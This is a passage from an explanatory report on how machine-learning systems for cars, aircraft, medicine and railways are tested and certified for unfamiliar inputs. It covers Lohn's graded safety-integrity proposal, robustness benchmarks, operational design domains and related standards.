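A small change is harder to define for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models under 133 distortion settings. On a general test of visual understanding, a severe loss of brightness lowered the nine main models' scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, but a mild "glass blur", which resembles a view through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. Stronger glass blur lowered scores less than mild glass blur did, so models got some pictures wrong under mild blur but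 right under stronger blur. Turning the pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points.

The averages hid the largest drops. For one model, Molmo2-8B, about 90% of the mild distortions lowered the score by no more than a point, but the worst of the 133 settings lowered it by 34. The worst failures were largely the same across models. All of these models were fairly small, and the leading commercial ones may do better, but a certifier could not have found the dangerous settings by looking for the pictures that seemed most distorted. The score on clean pictures would not have helped much either. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) found that high accuracy on clean chemistry and mathematics questions did not reliably predict how well a model handled blurred, rotated or cropped versions. These findings support Lohn's demand for separate OOD tests, though they complicate the idea that performance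 declines smoothly.

### New places, cameras and hospitals

All these distortions are artificial, and researchers usually apply them one at a time. Moving a wildlife camera to another forest, by contrast, changes the light, angle, vegetation and mix of animals together. *WILDS* (2020), an early collection of such natural shifts, included photographs from new cameras, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from later years. A tester can't increase the difference between two hospitals in steps, so they can measure performance at each but not how it declines as inputs gradually become less familiar.

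Performance can fall even when nobody meant to change the inputs. *Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists scores for a version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images: 66.7% on ImageNet, 60.9% on a second set of photographs that other researchers collected by closely following the original procedure, and 46.1% on sketches of the same kinds of object. Broad training like CLIP's helps most when only the visual style changes. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) tested models on fine-grained kitchen actions filmed from the cook's point of view. The best general-purpose model it tried scored 39.7%, while a standard model trained on the task in other settings scored 59.8%.

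Medicine has the most evidence on natural shifts. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six recent studies of CT and MRI systems that met their criteria. The usual measure was AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The median fall in AUC at new sites or in new groups of patients was only about 0.03. But when the developers of one system for detecting neck fractures tested it on older trauma patients, it wrongly flagged 30% of those without a fracture, up from 6%, though it still caught about 85% of fractures. That study had only 50 patients in each group. An earlier review that Suleman and colleagues cite covered 86 algorithms and found that 81% did worse on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.10 or more.

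Average accuracy can also hide how often a model makes the most dangerous error. *NeuroPlast* describes a small skin-cancer classifier, trained on images from Vienna, whose accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2% on images from Barcelona. The share of melanomas it caught, which matters more to a patient with melanoma, fell from an already poor 45.2% to 18.6%.

Other systems transfer well. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* reviews diagnostic models, including a brain-scan model that was slightly more accurate at a new hospital (98.2%, up from 96.4%) and a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside recordings. Variety in the training data seems to help. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* describes gynaecological ultrasound models, trained on images from 20 centres in eight countries, that performed well across centres and scanners and outperformed expert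 examiners.

Researchers have not checked how most medical models perform on unfamiliar inputs. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 18.8% of the studies tested their models on outside data, and the review suggests that groups with stronger models may have been more inclined to do so.

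## Setting and testing a standard for unfamiliar inputs

Lohn accepts that OOD detection is useful to a system that can stop or hand over control. But a car without a steering wheel cannot hand over control, and stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may be more dangerous than driving on. The passengers' safety then depends on how well the car handles the unfamiliar input, which detection does not measure.

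Handing control to a person can also make things worse. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives the example of a car driving cautiously on black ice. The driver has not noticed the ice, does not understand why the car is so slow, and takes control.

Detectors also make mistakes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a network learns only the features its training task requires. A network that never had to distinguish road surfaces may represent wet cement and dry concrete in the same way, so a detector that relies on those features would not flag the wet cement. False alarms are a problem too. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 99% of these but flags 1% of familiar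 scenes. In 100,000 scenes, it would raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

An alarm can still help a car when nobody can take over the driving. The National Academies suggest that the car slow down, turn up its headlights, or leave a wide margin around an unknown object that might move. But someone has to test these responses on unfamiliar inputs to check that they work.

Nor does good detection imply good performance. CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Lohn works, funded a Stanford study of more than 500 image models that recognised animal species, found cancer in medical images or classified land use from satellite pictures. The researchers measured five kinds of reliability:

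- accuracy on familiar inputs
- accuracy on slightly different inputs
- detection of very different inputs
- calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right
- resistance to deliberate attacks

Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on a broader task, which raised the combined score by more than 10% but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar inputs. CSET therefore warns standards bodies against using a single test of reliability.

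None of the five measures covers accuracy on very different inputs, which Lohn wants to test. One reason may be that accuracy is not always defined for such inputs. A stop sign in a snowstorm is still a stop sign, but a new type of tumour has no correct answer among the labels a model was trained on. For inputs with no correct label, a test has to measure whether the system acts safely.

### Grading inputs by unfamiliarity

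Lohn suggests a new class of safety integrity level for unfamiliar inputs, modelled on the rough ratings behind an ASIL. It sorts inputs into five grades, from In-Distribution to Very Far OOD. An assessor estimates how often each grade will occur and sets a failure rate that the system must meet in it. The overall failure rate is then

P(failure) = Σ P(grade) × P(failure | grade)

The table below applies this to a camera system trained in clear daylight. The weather and all the numbers are invented.

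| Grade | Share of inputs | Required failure rate | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight (In-Distribution) | 99% | 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Light drizzle | 0.9% | 10⁻³ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Heavy rain | 0.09% | 10⁻² | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Snowstorm | 0.009% | 10⁻¹ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Volcanic ash (Very Far OOD) | 0.001% | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| **Total** | 100% | | **about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴** |

The unfamiliar 1% of inputs causes 27% of the failures. A permitted failure rate of 1 for volcanic ash allows the system to fail every time it encounters ash, so the only protection is that ash is rare. Even the requirement for clear daylight is ambitious, since the best ImageNet model that Volkov and colleagues tested was wrong about 300 times as often as that requirement allows, on images with a single correct label.

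If the operator expands to a colder city where snowstorms are ten times as common, the total rises to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ even though the network is unchanged, and unfamiliar inputs cause more than half of the failures.

An ordinary test would give little warning of this. Showing an overall failure rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes about 22,000 independent inputs without a failure, and only about two of them would come from snowstorms. Testing each grade separately takes 30,000 inputs in clear daylight, 3,000 in drizzle, 300 in heavy rain and 30 in snow. This takes more work, but the assessor can then recalculate the overall failure rate for a colder city without repeating the tests.

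The sum still depends on frequencies that nobody has measured. Weather records would help estimate how often snowstorms occur, but Very Far OOD includes events that nobody has thought of. If such events make up one input in 100,000, a million independent inputs would contain only about ten, and the testers would have to recognise them.

There is also no agreed scale for how far an input is from the training data. A snowstorm is unfamiliar to a network trained in Arizona but not to one trained in Norway, so a regulator could not publish one list of grades for every network. How strange an input looks to people is a poor guide, since mild glass blur hurt the vision-language models' performance more than a severe loss of brightness did. Grading inputs by how badly the network handles them would make the test circular, because the failure rate would define the grades.

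The scale affects the total because testers have to collect or create the rare inputs on purpose. A network might pass a test of 30 artificial snowstorms that are much easier than real ones. If testers drew every input at random from real use, the scale would not affect the total, because any way of sorting the same inputs gives the same sum.

### Limiting the domain instead

Another approach is to fix an operational design domain and count failures only within it. Khlaaf proposes extending such domains from self-driving cars to AI in general. She compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular design under specific requirements, never "generic" vehicles. For an AI system, the domain description would cover its application, its users, how data reach it, the groups it might harm and the assets at risk. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of failure within the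 domain.

Pai counts the runway-sign detector's failures only within its domain, and requires the surrounding system to keep other inputs out. Testing then becomes a matter of sampling. The number of independent images needed is

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

where ε is the acceptable error in the measured miss rate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, Pai needs about 26,400 images, and they must be representative of the domain.

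Pai also wants the domain to include abnormal inputs, because aviation treats software that cannot handle them as having inadequate requirements. Pai suggests dividing the allowed failure probability into one part for lack of robustness and another for ordinary errors. This resembles Lohn's scheme but has two grades instead of five, and it too requires someone to estimate how often abnormal inputs occur.

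An input can be inside the domain and still be OOD, as when a car encounters a mattress on a motorway on a clear day. The National Academies call such settings "open worlds" because new kinds of object keep appearing in them. They add that a car may rely on a network to check whether it is still in its domain, for example by looking for fog, and that this network can also make errors.

BMW combined a narrow domain with tests under varied conditions for its first "eyes-off" driving system, which works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Engineers list conditions that might affect each sensor, measure their effects on a test track, and use data from vehicle fleets to estimate how often they occur. A simulation then combines the effects and frequencies into an overall risk.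 This calculation resembles Lohn's sum but uses physical conditions such as rain instead of distance from the training data. Engineers can measure how often it rains, but they will not test conditions missing from their list.

Werling and colleagues use invented data to show why testers should vary several conditions together. In their example, the distance y at which a sensor detects a vehicle entering the lane depends on the vehicle's offset (x₁), its angle (x₂) and the speed of the car carrying the sensor (x₃), each set to −1 for low or +1 for high. Apart from random noise,

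y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃

The two terms that contain the angle cancel out at low speed but add together at high speed. A 100-trial experiment that raised one condition at a time and kept the others low therefore found no effect of angle, while a 96-trial experiment that covered every combination found one. Lohn's experiment degraded photographs in one way at a time, so it could not have revealed such interactions.

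### Certifying by experience

Cars on real streets meet unfamiliar inputs at their natural frequency, so an operator could count accidents instead of estimating those frequencies. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is much better evidence of average safety on the road than any accuracy score on photographs.

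Waymo's record is still weak evidence by the standards for safety functions. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 270 million miles is 9 million hours. Even with no dangerous failures, that would show only that the failure rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is not low enough for ASIL B. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. Because US roads average a little over one death per 100 million miles, Waymo would need nearly 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars kill fewer people than average drivers do.

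On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

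Because nobody was hurt, the closure would not have worsened the 82% figure. A certifier who looks only at crashes can miss dangerous behaviour that happens not to cause one. The closure may not have been unfamiliar to the cars' networks, but it shows that a system with a good average can still have a serious weakness in one setting. California in effect responded by shrinking the operational design domain. A good record on city streets supports continued driving there, but it is much weaker evidence for driving on freeways or with substantially different software.

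The comparison with human drivers treats the car as an operator instead of a product. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to using average human performance as a threshold for safety-critical AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. They want elected bodies and regulators, not AI developers, to set the acceptable level of risk. Their paper is about military AI, and the objection is weaker on the road, where an injury is no worse because a human driver would have avoided the crash. It is more relevant when a regulator has to predict the next failure, since experience with human drivers would not suggest looking for failures that people avoid.

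Experience also comes too late to justify the first deployment. Werling and colleagues call this the "Approval Trap". A carmaker that relied on driving alone would need a large fleet and many years of testing before approval. They reduce the testing needed by measuring components separately. In one example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses, another misses once and the last misses twice. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops.

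That hundredfold saving depends on failures being independent, but radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from its background. Werling and colleagues' full method therefore models such shared causes of failure, though testers still have to know what those causes are.

### Standards and proposals since 2020

In March 2020, six months before Lohn's preprint, Braband and Schäbe wrote that an AI system may need a SIL if it performs a safety function, and that engineers can determine it as they would for any other control system. Lohn added the idea of grading the inputs. In *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Diemert and colleagues instead adjust the SIL for the complexity of the AI's task, so that more complex tasks call for more rigorous development.

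ISO/IEC TR 5469 says that a model's behaviour on unseen OOD inputs is typically impossible to verify, and recommends detecting such inputs and switching to a simpler backup. Lohn's tests are still possible, because measuring performance on a sample of snowstorms is much easier than verifying it for every possible snowstorm. The ISO/IEC report also suggests giving rare but dangerous events extra weight in the data, in proportion to their risk. Testers who do this have to correct for the extra weight before quoting a failure rate for real use.

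The document also recommends having a conventional program check the AI's proposed action and block anything outside safe limits, which does not require the system to recognise unfamiliar inputs. If the limits are too tight, the AI does little more than the conventional program would have done alone. The document is a technical report that offers guidance, so a manufacturer does not have to follow it.

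The National Academies come closer to Lohn by recommending both testing and detecting novel inputs. Developers would divide the domain into scenarios, require lower error rates in the more dangerous ones, and test every learned component in each scenario. They would also test the novelty detectors on unusual inputs held back from training. The National Academies concede that this works only if the novel inputs already known resemble future ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

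Standards for particular industries mostly rely on a stated domain or keep AI out of the most critical functions:

- **Cars:** Werling and colleagues find that ISO 26262 struggles with perception systems because it expects engineers to fix every error they find. ISO 21448 covers failures of perception and tests them in scenarios, but is vague about how to turn a target for the whole car into targets for its components. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on AI in cars, assumes that someone has already done this, and does not vary its development methods by integrity level.
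- **Aircraft:** The joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, had not yet published its standard for machine learning when Pai wrote in 2025. Guidance that the European regulator EASA issued in 2024 does not explain how to derive a network's performance requirements from an aircraft's safety target.
- **Railways:** *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that current standards do not fully address AI, and that railways do not use it for critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track. On the Copenhagen Metro, even door control is SIL 3.
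- **Industrial systems:** *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads IEC 61508 as recommending against AI at SIL 2 or above.

None of these documents sets a separate failure rate for each degree of unfamiliarity, as Lohn proposed.

The preprint seems to have had little influence. Searches for its title found no work that cites it, though they can miss entries in reference lists. The clearest mention is in Open Philanthropy's account of its grants. Pai does not cite the preprint, and CSET does not mention it in its summary of the five reliability measures, so the overlap with Lohn's ideas is not evidence that either drew on them.

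The later publications that CSET lists for Lohn are mostly about cybersecurity and computing power. The closest in subject is a 2022 study of physical patches designed to fool networks that detect objects in overhead images. None of the listed summaries discusses safety integrity levels or testing on unfamiliar inputs.
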